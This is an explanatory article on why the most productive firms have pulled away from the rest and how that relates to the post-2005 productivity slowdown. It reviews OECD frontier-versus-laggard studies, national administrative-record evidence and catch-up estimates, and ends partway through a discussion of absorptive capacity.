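# Superstar Firms and the Productivity Gap Between Firms: Evidence from the Global Slowdown and from AI

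## Productivity, differences between firms, and the slowdown

Productivity is the output that an economy, an industry or a firm gets from the labour and capital it uses. Over long periods it determines how fast living standards rise, because a country that cannot get more out of each hour of work can grow only by working more hours. In most rich countries, productivity has grown slowly since the mid-2000s. Over much of the same period, researchers who follow individual firms have found the most productive ones moving further ahead of the rest, notably in a study of company accounts from many countries. Others have found that "superstar" firms, which usually combine high productivity with a wage bill that is small relative to their revenue, have taken a growing share of their industries' sales.

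Economists still disagree about whether the slowdown and the widening gap have a common cause. Generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, has made the question more pressing because how much a new technology adds to an economy depends on how many firms learn to use it well.

### What the measures count

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. Output here usually means value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it pays other firms for materials and services. A firm can raise its labour productivity simply by buying more machines, so economists also compute multifactor productivity (MFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Some agencies call it total factor productivity. MFP reflects better technology and management, but also economies of scale, the movement of workers and capital between firms, and measurement error.

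Prices distort both measures, because a firm that charges more looks more productive. For example, two bakeries might each have ten workers, bake 1,000 loaves a day and spend €1 a loaf on ingredients. One is in a railway station and charges €4 a loaf, while the other has competitors on the same street and charges €3. Value added per worker is €300 a day at the station and €200 on the street, so the station bakery looks 50% more productive, although its workers bake the same number of loaves. Economists call productivity computed from sales or value added revenue-based productivity, and they use it because they do not observe each firm's own prices. Correcting for inflation does not help much, since researchers generally have only one price index for a whole industry.

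The bakeries also serve to define two other terms. If every worker earns €150 a day, a loaf costs €2.50 to make: €1 of ingredients and €1.50 of wages. The markup is the price divided by the cost of producing one more unit, which comes to 1.6 at the station and 1.2 on the street. The labour share is the part of value added that goes to workers, here 50% at the station and 75% on the street. (For American business outside farming it was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947.)

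A third bakery on the same street also charges €3, but its work is better organised, so each person bakes 150 loaves. Its value added per worker is €300, its labour share 50% and its markup 1.5. These figures are almost identical to those of the station bakery, which owes its lead to captive customers rather than good organisation. Much of the research on the productivity gap is an attempt to distinguish these two kinds of firm in data where they look alike.

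Concentration, the share of an industry's sales made by its largest few firms, rises whether the well-run bakery wins customers from its rivals or the station bakery buys up its rivals, so it does not distinguish between the two cases either.

Some of what makes a firm well run is intangible capital, meaning lasting assets without physical form, such as software, data, brands, training and ways of organising work. Digital capital is the portion that a firm builds to make its information technology productive, for instance by retraining staff and redesigning its ordering process around a new stock-control system. Company balance sheets and national accounts record such spending imperfectly. New international accounting rules will widen the coverage, but the OECD does not expect broadly comparable figures before the early 2030s. Until then, a firm with a large unrecorded stock of digital capital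 will appear to have high MFP, because MFP is calculated from the output that measured inputs don't explain.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice from firms that have it to firms that do not. When diffusion is quick, the productivity gap need not grow even if the leading firms keep inventing, because other firms soon adopt their inventions.

### How far apart firms already were

Large productivity differences between firms are not new. Economists call the spread of productivity within an industry its dispersion, and often measure it by dividing the productivity of the firm at the 90th percentile by that of the firm at the 10th. They usually take the natural log of this ratio and state it in log points, which are hundredths of a log unit. For small differences, one log point is close to 1%, but for large differences the percentage is noticeably higher. A gap of 65 log points,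 for example, corresponds to a ratio of about 1.9, or a difference of about 90%.

The best-known estimate of the productivity gap comes from Chad Syverson's 2011 survey, *What Determines Productivity?* Within narrow US manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of multifactor productivity (MFP) made on average 1.92 times as much from the same measured inputs as the plant at the 10th. For labour productivity, which also reflects how much equipment each worker has, Syverson's earlier work put the ratio at about four to one. These plants operated in one country and made broadly similar things, so differences between countries or sectors cannot explain the gap. Part of it certainly reflects differences in prices, since most such estimates measure output by revenue.

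Size explains little of the variation in productivity between firms. According to the OECD's *Productivity growth in a challenging global environment* (2026), firms with fewer than 250 workers had on average 65% of the sales per person of larger firms in 2024, and this difference has widened since 2013 in 20 of 32 countries. The 65% is a rough guide, because sales per person overstates the productivity of firms that mainly resell other firms' goods. Yet about 95% of the variance in productivity within an industry is among firms of similar size, so a productivity leader may well be small and many large firms are mediocre.

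The productivity gap between firms was already wide, so the questions are why it grew and whether its growth is related to the slowdown.

### The slowdown in official figures

The table below compares the OECD's figures for annual labour productivity growth in the median OECD country with figures for US private business outside farming from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026).

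| Average growth per year | Early 2000s | Up to 2019 | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity, median OECD country | 2.0% (2001–07) | 1.0% (2008–19) | 0.8% (2020–24) |
| Labour productivity, US business | 2.7% (2000–07) | 1.5% (2007–19) | 2.2% (2019–25) |
| MFP, US business | 1.3% (2000–07) | 0.6% (2007–19) | 1.0% (2019–25) |

Labour productivity growth in the median OECD country halved and then slipped a little further. Multifactor productivity (MFP) growth fell more, from an average of about 1.5% a year across 21 countries in 2000–07 to 0.8% in 2010–19 and roughly −0.3% in 2023–24, when the typical country was producing slightly less from the same labour and capital. The OECD estimates that output per hour in the major member economies would now be at least 10% higher if the pre-2007 pace had continued.

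American productivity growth had already dropped below its long-run average in 2006, two years before the worst of the financial crisis. The crisis and the weak investment that followed surely made the slowdown worse, but another cause was already at work. In the United States, slower MFP growth accounts for 0.7 of the 1.2 percentage point fall in labour productivity growth between 2000–07 and 2007–19, so a shortage of new equipment cannot be the main cause there.

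Early estimates put whole-economy labour productivity growth in 2025 at 1.4% in the European Union, up from 0.2% in 2024 and slightly above its 2010–19 average. Growth was probably near 1.3% in Japan and 1.8% in Korea. One good year after a very bad one is weak evidence of a lasting improvement in the EU, where output per hour fell from about 90% of the American level in 2000 to 75% in 2024.

The United States is the exception. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 5 November. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 2.4% higher than a year earlier, according to revised figures the Bureau published on 8 December. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% in the previous business cycle and 2.2% since 1947. The OECD's US figure for 2025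 is lower, at 1.7%, because it covers the whole economy, including government.

The American slowdown in labour productivity growth is over, at least for now, but in most of the OECD it had not ended by 2024. Twelve years of growth at 1.5% instead of 2.2% left American output per hour about 8% below the path it would otherwise have followed, and growth of 2.3% a year closes that gap only very slowly. MFP has also recovered less strongly than labour productivity. It grew 1.5% in 2024 and 0.9% in 2025, a figure the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised up from 0.8%. More than half of labour productivity growth in 2025 came from additional capital per hour and a more skilled workforce.

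The OECD calls the recent figures tentative signals consistent with an effect from AI, and notes that MFP grew fastest in information services and professional services, where many firms use AI. It also lists other possible causes, including firms' digital investment during the pandemic and the end of labour hoarding, the practice of keeping more staff than current output requires. We cannot separate these causes using aggregate data, or tell whether a few firms or very many produced the improvement.

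### Why a wider gap can go with slow or fast growth

A widening productivity gap between the best firms and the rest does not by itself show that average productivity is rising or that it is stagnating. Suppose that leading firms employ 10% of workers and produce 200 per worker, while all other firms employ 90% and produce 60. Average output per worker is 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 60 = 74. In each case below, the leaders' productivity grows by 3%, to 206.

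| Growth in other firms | Leaders' share of workers afterwards | Leaders' productivity relative to others | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10% | 3.33 → 3.42 | 1.2% |
| 2% | 10% | 3.33 → 3.37 | 2.3% |
| 0.5% | 12% | 3.33 → 3.42 | 5.1% |
| 0.5% | 9% | 3.33 → 3.42 | −0.8% |

The gap widens in every row, and the total does anything from shrinking slightly to booming.

Growth in the first row is roughly half that in the second, a drop about as large as the median OECD country's after 2007. The leaders' productivity grows by 3% a year in both rows, so the loss comes entirely from the other firms, which make 73% of all output in this example. To make up for it by themselves, the leaders would have to raise their productivity by about 7% a year.

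The third row shows the effect of workers moving to more productive firms, which economists call reallocation. Each percentage point of the workforce that moves from an ordinary firm to a leading one adds about 2% to the total, because each mover goes from producing 60 to producing 206. The gain comes once per move, so reallocation raises growth only while workers keep moving, and a shift of two points in a single year would be large. In the fourth row, the leading firms pull further ahead in productivity while their share of employment shrinks, as could happen if they automate and lay people off, and the economy as a whole becomes less productive.

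The calculation in the third row assumes that a new worker at a leading firm will produce as much as the existing ones. That is reasonable, up to a point, for the well-run bakery. But the station bakery can sell only so many loaves at €4, and if it doubled its staff, it would have to cut its price or leave bread unsold. How much an economy gains when its leading firms expand therefore depends on why those firms lead.

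### Three readings of the gap

One possibility is that leading firms have become more efficient. Better software, management or scale would let them produce more from the same inputs, and concentration would rise as customers moved to them. Prices should then fall or at least rise slowly, and the leaders should expand output. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the productivity slowdown unless something also went wrong at other firms or workers did not move to the leaders in large numbers.

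The productivity gap between firms may instead reflect market power. If leading firms face weaker competition and charge higher prices, revenue-based measures will show higher productivity even if those firms produce no more from the same inputs. Markups should then rise without a matching fall in costs. Leaders would also have reason to hold output down and less reason to innovate, which would slow aggregate growth. High markups alone don't confirm this explanation, however, because efficient firms can have them too.

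If weaker diffusion is the cause, the problem lies outside the leading firms. Leaders might be improving no faster than before while other firms take longer to copy them, perhaps because the methods worth copying now depend on digital capital that competitors cannot buy. Firms that start behind would then catch up more slowly, and growth would fall mainly among firms below the top, as in the first row of the table.

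These explanations can overlap. The OECD lists both reduced diffusion of knowledge between firms and the growing market power of firms rich in intangibles among the possible causes of the long slowdown in MFP. The same data or software could make a firm more efficient, shield it from competition and be hard to imitate. But the explanations have different implications for AI. If leading firms are ahead because they are more efficient, AI's effect on overall productivity depends largely on whether they hire and expand as they adopt it. If they are ahead because of market power, they would keep part of any gain as profit. If the problem is weak diffusion, AI could work very well in a few firms and barely affect national statistics.

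## Company accounts across countries: the top 5% and the rest

The best-known evidence that top firms have pulled away from the rest comes from work at the OECD by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal. They published a first version in 2015, revised it in 2016, and gave the fullest account in *The Best versus the Rest* (2019). The finding shaped policy advice almost at once. In *The future of productivity* (2015), the OECD blamed the slowdown on a "breakdown of the diffusion machine", meaning that the most advanced firms were still innovating but their innovations were spreading more slowly to other firms.

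### Building a global frontier

Andrews and colleagues took their data from Orbis, a commercial database of company accounts that Bureau van Dijk gathers from credit-rating agencies, central banks and financial data firms. They used accounts from 24 OECD countries for 1997 to 2014, left out farming and finance, and kept only firms that averaged more than 20 employees over their years in the data. They converted the accounts into common prices and computed each firm's value added as the sum of its profit, depreciation, tax, interest and wages. They also dropped firms whose figures had ever jumped or collapsed in a single year, because such changes often result from mergers or break-ups and would distort the averages. This may also have removed a few firms that really did grow that fast.

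The frontier is the most productive 5% of firms in each industry and year, with all 24 countries ranked together. Every other firm is called a laggard, so the term covers 95% of the sample, including many sound businesses. Industries are fairly broad ("two-digit" in the official classification), such as basic metals or retail trade. The firms in the frontier change every year as the ranking changes, but their number is fixed at 5% of the industry's median number of firms, which comes to 83 in basic metals and 400 to 500 in retail, wholesale and construction. Andrews and colleagues fixed the number because Orbis covers more firms over time, many of the additions are small, and a frontier that grew with the database would take in weaker firms.

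Google, Samsung and BMW are atypical frontier firms. The average manufacturer at the labour productivity frontier had 45 employees in 2013, slightly fewer than the average laggard's 49. It sold about three times as much as the average laggard, had three times the capital per worker and paid wages about 60% higher. Most frontier firms are therefore not superstars in the sense of dominating their industry's sales. The headline figures are simple averages across firms, so Google has the same weight as a manufacturer with 45 employees.

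### How far the groups moved apart

The table shows labour productivity growth from 2001 to 2013, the years Orbis covers best. The first two columns are in log points a year, and the others compound those rates over the twelve years.

| | Frontier, per year | Laggards, per year | Frontier, total | Laggards, total | Rise in the ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.8 | 0.6 | 40% | 7% | 30% |
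| Services | 3.6 | 0.4 | 54% | 5% | 47% |

In manufacturing, the gap grew by 2.2 log points a year from 2001 to 2013, or about 30% in total. By 2013 a frontier manufacturer produced about 3.7 times as much value added per worker as a laggard, implying a ratio of about 2.8 in 2001, so the gap was already wide when the series began. The 2015 version of the paper, which defined the frontier as the top 50 or 100 firms in each industry, gave a similar result. Canada's Future Skills Centre quotes its figures for manufacturing in the 2000s as productivity growth of 3.5% a year at the frontier and 0.5% elsewhere.

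About three quarters of the productivity gap that had built up between frontier and laggard firms by 2013 already existed in 2007, according to the OECD's *The best versus the rest*, a reprint of the 2016 version. Before the financial crisis, from 2001 to 2007, frontier productivity grew by 4–5% a year and laggard productivity by about 1%. From 2008, frontier productivity grew by about 1% a year and laggard productivity by roughly zero.

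Andrews and colleagues argue that the striking feature of the slowdown is the growing gap between frontier firms and the rest, more than any slowing at the frontier itself. That is a fair description of 2001–13 as a whole. But after 2008, annual productivity growth fell by three or four percentage points at the frontier, where it had been faster, and by about one point among laggards. The growing gap therefore fits the years before the crisis, when aggregate growth began to weaken, much better than the stagnation that followed.

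Extra equipment explains little of the productivity gap between frontier firms and laggards. In manufacturing, the whole gap is in multifactor productivity (MFP), and laggards added capital per worker slightly faster than frontier firms. In services, frontier firms pulled ahead in both MFP and capital per worker. Some of the MFP gap may reflect investment in brands, training and organisation that balance sheets omit. The study estimates that higher markups at frontier firms account for less than a third of the MFP gap.

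### Data services and the very top

Andrews and colleagues looked for signs of "winner-takes-all" competition, in which one or a few firms capture most of a market. They expected to find it in information and communication technology (ICT) services, where serving one more customer costs almost nothing and a platform becomes more useful as more people join it.

The labour productivity gap between frontier firms and laggards widened fastest in data services, the industry of data processing, hosting and web portals that includes Google. In a regression on about 870,000 annual observations of firms, the gap grew by 6.0 log points a year in data services, compared with 3.0 in most services and 1.9 in manufacturing. At 6 log points a year, the ratio between the two groups' productivity doubles in about twelve years.

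In data services, the most productive 2% of firms also pulled away from the rest of the top 5%, by 3.4 points a year, compared with 0.5 in services as a whole and no detectable difference in manufacturing. But there are only 3,137 observations for data services over the whole period, or about 175 firms a year, so the top 2% is three or four companies. That is too few to support a general statement about digital markets.

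Sales followed a similar pattern. Frontier firms gained market share from laggards in manufacturing and gained more in services, most of all in ICT services. Average employment, however, grew at about the same pace in both groups, so these economies gained little from workers moving from weak firms to strong ones. Frontier firms could have gained sales share without gaining employment share because they automated work and won business on price, because they raised prices, or because their parent companies booked more of the group's income in those firms' accounts.

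### Wider gaps and weaker industries

A wider gap can go with fast or slow growth overall, so Andrews and colleagues tested the link. Across 54 industries, they regressed the five-year change in each industry's overall MFP on the five-year change in its gap, allowing for a separate trend in each industry and for shocks common to all. The coefficient was −0.244, so an industry whose gap widened by an extra 10 log points over five years had MFP growth about 2.4 points lower over the same period. At the average pace of widening, about 2.3 points a year, this comes to 0.6 percentage points less MFP growth a year.

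The negative coefficient means that laggards' poor performance accounted for much of the widening in the industries where the gap grew most. If only the frontier firms had improved, industry productivity would have risen as the gap widened.

Laggards' productivity enters both sides of the regression, so any error in measuring it pushes the gap one way and industry productivity the other, which biases the test towards finding a negative link. The 2016 version reduces this problem by taking industry productivity from EU KLEMS, a separate database of industry accounts, for 12 countries between 1998 and 2007. According to the OECD, a rise of 0.3 log units in the gap, roughly the increase between 2001 and 2007, was associated with a 3.5% lower level of MFP. The whole slowdown lowered MFP by about 6% over those years.

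The two sources agree, which is encouraging, but the relationship is less certain than the main estimate suggests. When Andrews and colleagues measured the gap in labour productivity instead of MFP, the five-year coefficient on average productivity fell to −0.124 and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, although versions using medians or six-year changes held up better. The regression also does not establish cause, since a collapse in demand could hurt an industry's weaker firms and its total productivity at the same time.

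### Measuring catch-up

Standard growth theory predicts that firms far behind the frontier should grow faster than firms close to it, because they have more to copy. Andrews and colleagues estimated how strong this tendency was and whether it had changed. Stripped of its controls, their equation is

Δm(i,t) = δ × [F(t−1) − m(i,t−1)] + γ × ΔF(t) + ε(i,t)

Here m(i,t) is the log of firm i's MFP in year t, F is the average log MFP of the frontier in its industry, and Δ is the change from the previous year. The term in square brackets is the firm's distance from the frontier a year earlier. The coefficient δ is the share of this distance that the firm closes in a year, γ is the share of the frontier's growth that it picks up, and ε is everything else. The full equation also controls for the firm's size, age and industry, and for conditions in its country each year. Andrews and colleagues let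 δ and γ differ between periods.

The catch-up rate δ fell almost 30%, from 0.147 in the late 1990s to 0.106 in 2010–14, and most of the decline had happened by 2007. A firm with half the frontier's MFP, which puts it 69 log points behind, got about 10 points of extra growth a year from catch-up in the first period and about 7 in the last. The OECD calculates that the time an average laggard needs to close half its gap rose from about 4.3 years to about 6. Growth at the frontier also seems to have passed through less strongly, with γ falling from 0.20 to 0.11, though that estimate is imprecise.

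The estimates are large and come from almost 900,000 observations, but they don't directly measure firms copying the leaders. In a given industry and year, the frontier's productivity is the same for every firm, so firms' distances from it differ only because their own productivity differs. The coefficient therefore mostly reflects how quickly low-productivity firms rise and high-productivity firms fall back. In this regression, a firm that loses a big contract one year and replaces it the next looks the same as one that has learned from the leaders. Andrews and colleagues acknowledge this when they add controls for each industry in each year and interpret the lower coefficient as greater persistence in firms' positions. Slower diffusion would have this effect, but so would steadier demand or better record-keeping.

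They also simulated 1,000 firms to see what could make the gap grow. With the catch-up rate δ at 0.15 and weak firms more likely to close, the gap did not keep growing. It did when they made catch-up weaken over time, let firms close at random, and had new firms start at ever lower productivity. Larger random shocks to firms were not a plausible alternative, because shocks big enough to open the gap would also have made the frontier grow several times faster than it did. The simulation shows that catch-up has to weaken, but it cuts δ by 20% every two years, which leaves about a quarter of it after twelve years, whereas the estimated decline left almost three quarters. It also assumes that new firms become less productive over time, while in Orbis the productivity of young firms rose relative to established ones. It is still unclear whether the measured slowdown in catch-up is big enough to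 explain the measured gap.

The frontier has become harder to enter. In 2001–03, 48% of frontier firms in services had been at the frontier a year earlier, and 69% had been in the top fifth of their industry. By 2011–13 these shares had risen to 55% and 77%. In manufacturing, the share already at the frontier a year earlier rose less, from 53% to 59%. One possible obstacle is that frontier technologies reach ordinary firms only after the best firms in each country have adapted them to national conditions. Andrews and colleagues suggested this in 2015, and the OECD's *A reflection on the past 10 years, and future priorities* also describes it. If so, a country with few strong firms of its own would be slow to benefit from advances elsewhere.

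Entry and exit also weakened among laggards. The share of firms no more than five years old fell, and a larger share of firms over ten years old survived despite at least two consecutive years of losses. These survivors' productivity declined relative to that of healthy firms in the same age group. Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2017) conclude in *The best vs the rest*, a shorter account, that weak firms can now survive more easily without adopting better practices, and that fewer newcomers push them to do so. The Orbis sample is not ideal for measuring entry because it starts at 20 employees and so misses most firms in their early years. The evidence on loss-making firms is stronger, although the period includes the financial crisis and its aftermath, which would have produced many such firms anyway.

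### The regulation test

Firms that face little competition have less reason to adopt better methods. To test whether this helps explain the gap, Andrews and colleagues used the OECD's index of product market regulation, which scores an industry's rules from 0 to 6, with higher scores for rules that restrict competition more. They had scores for ten service industries: electricity, gas, telecoms, post, road, rail and air transport, retail, legal and accounting services, and engineering and architecture. They compared five-year changes in the index with five-year changes in the MFP gap between the global frontier and each country's own laggards, using data for 14 countries, not including the United States.

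Using changes removes the effect of anything permanent about a country or an industry, such as a long tradition of small family shops. Controls for each country in each year also remove the effect of recessions that hit all its industries together. The estimated coefficient was between 0.21 and 0.23, so halving an industry's regulation score was associated with a gap roughly 15 log points narrower than it would otherwise have been.

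Andrews and colleagues then asked what would have happened if every industry had liberalised as fast as telecoms. In legal and accounting services the gap widened by 3.8% a year, and their estimates imply that reform at that pace would have removed 1.7 percentage points of this. On average across the industries, the estimated reduction was about 40% of the widening in the 2019 version, and up to 50% in Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal (2016).

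The 40% is the part of the widening that faster reform might have offset. Rules generally became looser between 1998 and 2013, so tighter regulation cannot have widened the gap between firms. Something else did, perhaps the technologies themselves, and governments that liberalised slowly did less to counter it.

Reforms do not happen at random. Inefficient firms may lobby for protection, which would make regulation look more harmful than it is, and governments may reform when an industry is already doing badly, which would make regulation look less harmful than it is. Andrews and colleagues tried to correct for this with instrumental variables, which should affect the productivity gap only by changing the likelihood of reform. One was how strict the rules had been five years earlier, because strictly regulated industries have more left to reform. Another was the average reform in the same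 industry in other countries, because governments copy each other. The first gave a coefficient of 0.34, which was borderline significant, and the second gave 0.68.

Both instruments are imperfect. Strict rules can hold laggards back for years whether or not anyone reforms them. A new technology such as mobile telephony can lead many governments to open the same market and also change the productivity gap between firms in that market. The 2016 version partly addresses this problem with a second method that controls for worldwide shocks to each industry, and the link remained, though with weaker statistical support. The estimates all have the same sign but differ by a factor of three, so there is more reason to trust their direction than their size.

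It is also unclear how widely the result applies. The index mainly measures whether competitors can use the network in telecoms, while for law firms and architects it measures qualification rules and how fees are set. An equal percentage cut in the two scores may therefore have quite different effects on how quickly the weaker firms improve. The evidence for manufacturing is only indirect. In the 2016 version, manufacturers that bought more from heavily regulated service industries had wider gaps.

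### The update to 2020

The published growth rates stop in 2013. The OECD redrew the labour productivity chart for 2003 to 2020, using the 2023 edition of Orbis, for the tenth anniversary of its Global Forum on Productivity. It again presented the gap as widening in both manufacturing and services.

It is harder to tell whether the gap kept growing after 2013, because the OECD gives no growth rates for the added years. Its new chart starts in 2003 and includes most of the fast divergence before the crisis, so the gap would be wider at the end than at the beginning even if nothing had changed since 2013. The update is good evidence that laggards had not made up the lost ground by 2020, but weak evidence of how fast firms diverged during the 2010s. It also covers only labour productivity. The estimates for MFP, catch-up and regulation still end in 2013 or 2014, and even the longer series ends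 before generative AI was in ordinary business use.

### What Orbis leaves out

Fixing the number of frontier firms affects the results more than Andrews and colleagues suggest. As Orbis adds small firms, a fixed number becomes a smaller and more select fraction of the sample, and the newcomers pull down the average of the rest. When the researchers instead kept the frontier at exactly 5% of the sample, the labour productivity gap widened by 1.4 points a year in manufacturing, down from 1.9, and by 1.4 in services other than data services, down from 3.0. The extra divergence in services, one of the study's main findings, therefore disappears except in data services, where the gap still widened by about 4.2 points a year. Letting the frontier expand admits weaker firms and so understates its growth, while fixing the number tends to overstate it. The true figure for most services probably lies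 between the two estimates.

The top 5% in 2013 were more productive than the top 5% in 2001, but they were largely different firms, so growth of 2.8 points a year does not show that any particular firm grew that fast. The group's average can rise even if no firm improves. If firms' results start to swing more from year to year, the top firms in any one year will have had more luck, which raises their average. To check for this, Andrews and colleagues ranked firms by their average productivity over three years, which evens out much of the luck. The gap then widened slightly faster, by 2.4 points a year in manufacturing, so lucky years are an unlikely explanation.

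The coverage of the United States is a more serious limitation. Orbis gets its American accounts from a supplier of data on listed companies, so ordinary American firms with, say, 60 employees are mostly missing. The leading American companies are included and probably grouped correctly in the top 5%, but "the rest" is largely European, Japanese and Korean. Some of the global gap may therefore be a gap between countries. American companies also report for the whole group, including foreign subsidiaries, whereas most European accounts in Orbis cover a single legal entity. The catch-up and regulation regressions allow for differences between countries in each year, but the headline growth rates do not.

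The sample excludes firms with fewer than 20 employees, and Orbis tends to under-represent small and young firms above that size. Andrews and colleagues therefore advise particular caution about the growth of laggards. They compared their series with national accounts, which include small firms and the self-employed, and found that output per worker for whole industries followed the laggards' path fairly closely. The near-stagnation of laggards is therefore unlikely to be just a product of which firms are in the database.

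Because value added includes profits, multinationals can distort measured productivity by moving profits between subsidiaries. Suppose a multinational moves its patents to a subsidiary with 25 employees in a low-tax country and charges its other subsidiaries for using them. The small subsidiary then reports very high value added per worker and joins the frontier, while the subsidiaries that make the products look less productive. Frontier firms belong to multinational groups more often than other firms do, and their sales rose without a matching rise in employment, a pattern that profit shifting would produce. When Andrews and colleagues kept only independent firms and the combined accounts of whole groups, the gap still widened. This is the most reassuring of their checks, though it removed a large part of the sample, and the ownership records may be incomplete in the early years.

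The gap still widens after these checks, and the evidence is strongest for the years before 2008 and for digital services. The checks cannot correct for firms missing from Orbis. National statistical offices have records on nearly all the businesses in their own countries, large and small, and some of those records differ from Orbis on where the gap opened.

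## Official business records: which end of the distribution moved

Statistical offices use administrative records that cover even the smallest businesses, so they capture small and struggling firms much better than Orbis does. But data on individual firms are confidential, so researchers cannot combine the French, Danish and Australian files and rank all the firms together.

In the OECD's MultiProd project, OECD staff write the code and experts in each country run it on their own confidential files. The experts send back only summary statistics, which OECD staff then check with them, according to the OECD's *Diagnosis and policy action for sustainable and inclusive productivity growth* (2024). One such statistic might be the average productivity of the least productive 10% of Danish retailers in 2008. Because every country runs the same code, the figures are comparable. However, researchers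 must choose their groups of firms in advance, and they cannot look at any single firm or rank firms from different countries against each other. MultiProd therefore has a frontier for each country but no global one.

The program's coverage is also uneven. The 13 countries with data on firms of every size are Australia, Canada, Switzerland and ten others in or neighbouring the European Union. They do not include Germany, Britain, the United States or Japan. Australia, Ireland and Italy lack full productivity data for all firms, so the program reweights survey data to match the business register. The data cover 18 years for France, Finland and Norway but only four for Switzerland.

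### The bottom fell behind

Berlingieri, Blanchenay and Criscuolo (2024), in *The great divergence(s)*, used MultiProd data from 12 countries and found that productivity dispersion had risen in both manufacturing and market services. The bottom of the distribution accounted for most of the increase. The 2017 version, which covered 16 countries, found that the top pulled away only in services and only after 2005. It also traced the increase in dispersion to differences between firms in the same sector rather than to shifts of activity between sectors.

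The spread of average wages between firms grew more in sectors where the spread of productivity grew more, and the link was stronger at the bottom of the distribution than at the top. The 2024 version interprets this with a framework in which more productive firms charge higher markups, pay workers less relative to what they produce, or both. On that interpretation, market power accounts for some of the measured productivity gap, but it does not explain why the weakest firms in particular fell further behind.

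This is a different picture from the one in Orbis, where a global top 5% left everyone else behind.

### Can both pictures be right?

Part of the disagreement comes from how economists measure the gap. Suppose an industry in one country has 100 firms. The median firm produces 100 per worker, the firm at the 90th percentile 200 and the firm at the 10th percentile 50. Over ten years, output per worker rises by half at the top five firms, falls by a fifth at the bottom 15 and stays the same at the other 80. An economist who compares the average of the top 5% with the average of the rest will find that the top pulled ahead. One who uses percentile ratios will find that the 90th percentile is still twice the median, while the median has gone from 2 to 2.5 times the 10th percentile, and will conclude that the bottom fell behind. Both are correct, but these percentile ratios miss the gains at the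 top because they ignore changes above the 90th percentile.

The measured gap also depends on which countries the data cover. If the best Danish firms keep pace with the typical Danish firm while the best firms in the world speed up, the gap at the top of the Danish distribution does not change, but nearly all Danish firms fall further below the global frontier. Orbis includes the leading American companies, while MultiProd includes no American firms.

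Firm size has the opposite effect. The average firm in MultiProd's bottom 10% has about six employees, so most of the firms that fell furthest behind were probably too small for the Orbis sample, which includes only firms with at least 20.

These differences reconcile much of the evidence for manufacturing, where the global frontier could pull away without any change at the top of each national distribution. They reconcile less of the evidence for services. In Orbis, the gap in services was already widening fast between 2001 and 2007, while in the official records the top diverged after 2005, so the two periods overlap by only two or three years. The official timing deserves more weight because the extra divergence in services in Orbis shrinks a great deal when the frontier is a constant share of the sample.

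### Who the laggards are

If most of the movement was at the bottom of the distribution, it matters what sort of firms are there. *Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) studies these firms in the 13 MultiProd countries between 1995 and 2014. It defines laggards as the least productive 40% of firms in each country, industry and year, a far narrower group than the 95% that count as laggards in the global study. The table gives typical figures across countries, industries and years, with firms grouped by labour productivity.

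| Group | Productivity (median group = 1) | Average age | Average employees | Share of jobs | Share of value added | Yearly growth, log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 10% | 0.21 | 10.4 | 6 | 4.7% | 0.7% | +38 |
| 10th–40th percentile | 0.64 | 12.4 | 12 | 24.8% | 10.9% | +9 |
| 40th–60th percentile | 1 | 13.7 | 19 | 20.1% | 14.0% | −1 |
| 60th–90th percentile | 1.52 | 14.6 | 27 | 37.9% | 39.8% | −7 |
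| Top 10% | 3.33 | 14.4 | 26 | 11.9% | 33.7% | −18 |

Laggards provide almost 30% of jobs but less than 12% of value added. They are younger and smaller than other firms. Berlingieri and colleagues also cite British figures for 2003–15, in which about 93% of the firms in the bottom 10% had fewer than ten employees and 44% were between one and five years old. Many laggards are new businesses that are not yet established, and some of those will close within a few years. This is evidence against the idea that the bottom consists mostly of "zombies", old firms that survive although they can't cover their costs.

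Low prices may also make young firms look less productive than they are. Earlier research on industries with price data found that entrants usually charge less than established firms, perhaps because they still have to win customers. Revenue-based productivity then understates how much entrants produce.

In the last column, the top 10% lose 18 log points a year because firms often reach that group in an exceptionally good year and then return to normal, not because the best firms are in permanent decline. Firms in the bottom 10% likewise recover from an exceptionally bad year. The column also counts only firms that survive the year, and many at the bottom do not.

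### How fast laggards catch up

To separate catching up from other influences, the study estimates an equation much like the one used on Orbis:

Δp = (β₁ + β₂X) × gap + λ × ΔF + controls

Here Δp is the yearly growth of a laggard group's log productivity. As before, the gap is the group's distance from the frontier a year earlier, and ΔF is the frontier's growth. But the frontier is now the top 10% of firms in the same country and industry. The equation also adds X, a feature of the industry such as its software spending. If β₂ is negative, laggards catch up more slowly in industries with higher X.

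MultiProd can compare firms only with the national frontier, but that is probably the right comparison for weak firms. Earlier studies found that weak firms' growth follows the best firms in their own country more closely than the best in the world.

On average, laggards close about 19% of their labour productivity gap and 13% of their MFP gap each year. The MFP figure is close to the 11–15% that Andrews and colleagues found against the global frontier. Younger laggards catch up faster. In the seven countries with usable data, the estimates imply that a laggard group with an average age of ten closes about 18% of its labour productivity gap in a year, and one with an average age of 15 about 13%. If the frontier stood still, the younger group would halve its gap in three and a half years and the older one in just over five.

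Catch-up also tends to be slower in industries that are more digital or knowledge-intensive. The study uses eight measures of this, including investment in computers and software, purchases of IT services, the amount of computer work in jobs, and the share of hours worked by highly skilled staff. The association has the same sign for all eight, for both labour productivity and MFP. The table shows the two simplest comparisons. The years in the last column again assume that the frontier stands still.

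| Industries | Share of MFP gap closed per year | Years to close half |
|---|---|---|
| Less digital | 17% | 3.6 |
| Digital-intensive | 9% | 7.0 |
| Less knowledge-intensive services | 18% | 3.5 |
| Knowledge-intensive services | 9% | 7.6 |

Law and accounting firms, IT services and electronics are consistently among the slowest. The difference remains when the researchers leave out the industries that produce the technology, so it doesn't come only from those industries.

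The usual explanation is absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise, take in and apply useful outside knowledge. A small wholesaler can buy the same warehouse software as the market leader, but it also needs the digital capital that makes the software useful, such as training and reorganised work. Banks are reluctant to lend for this capital because it makes poor collateral. The leader can also pay skilled staff more.

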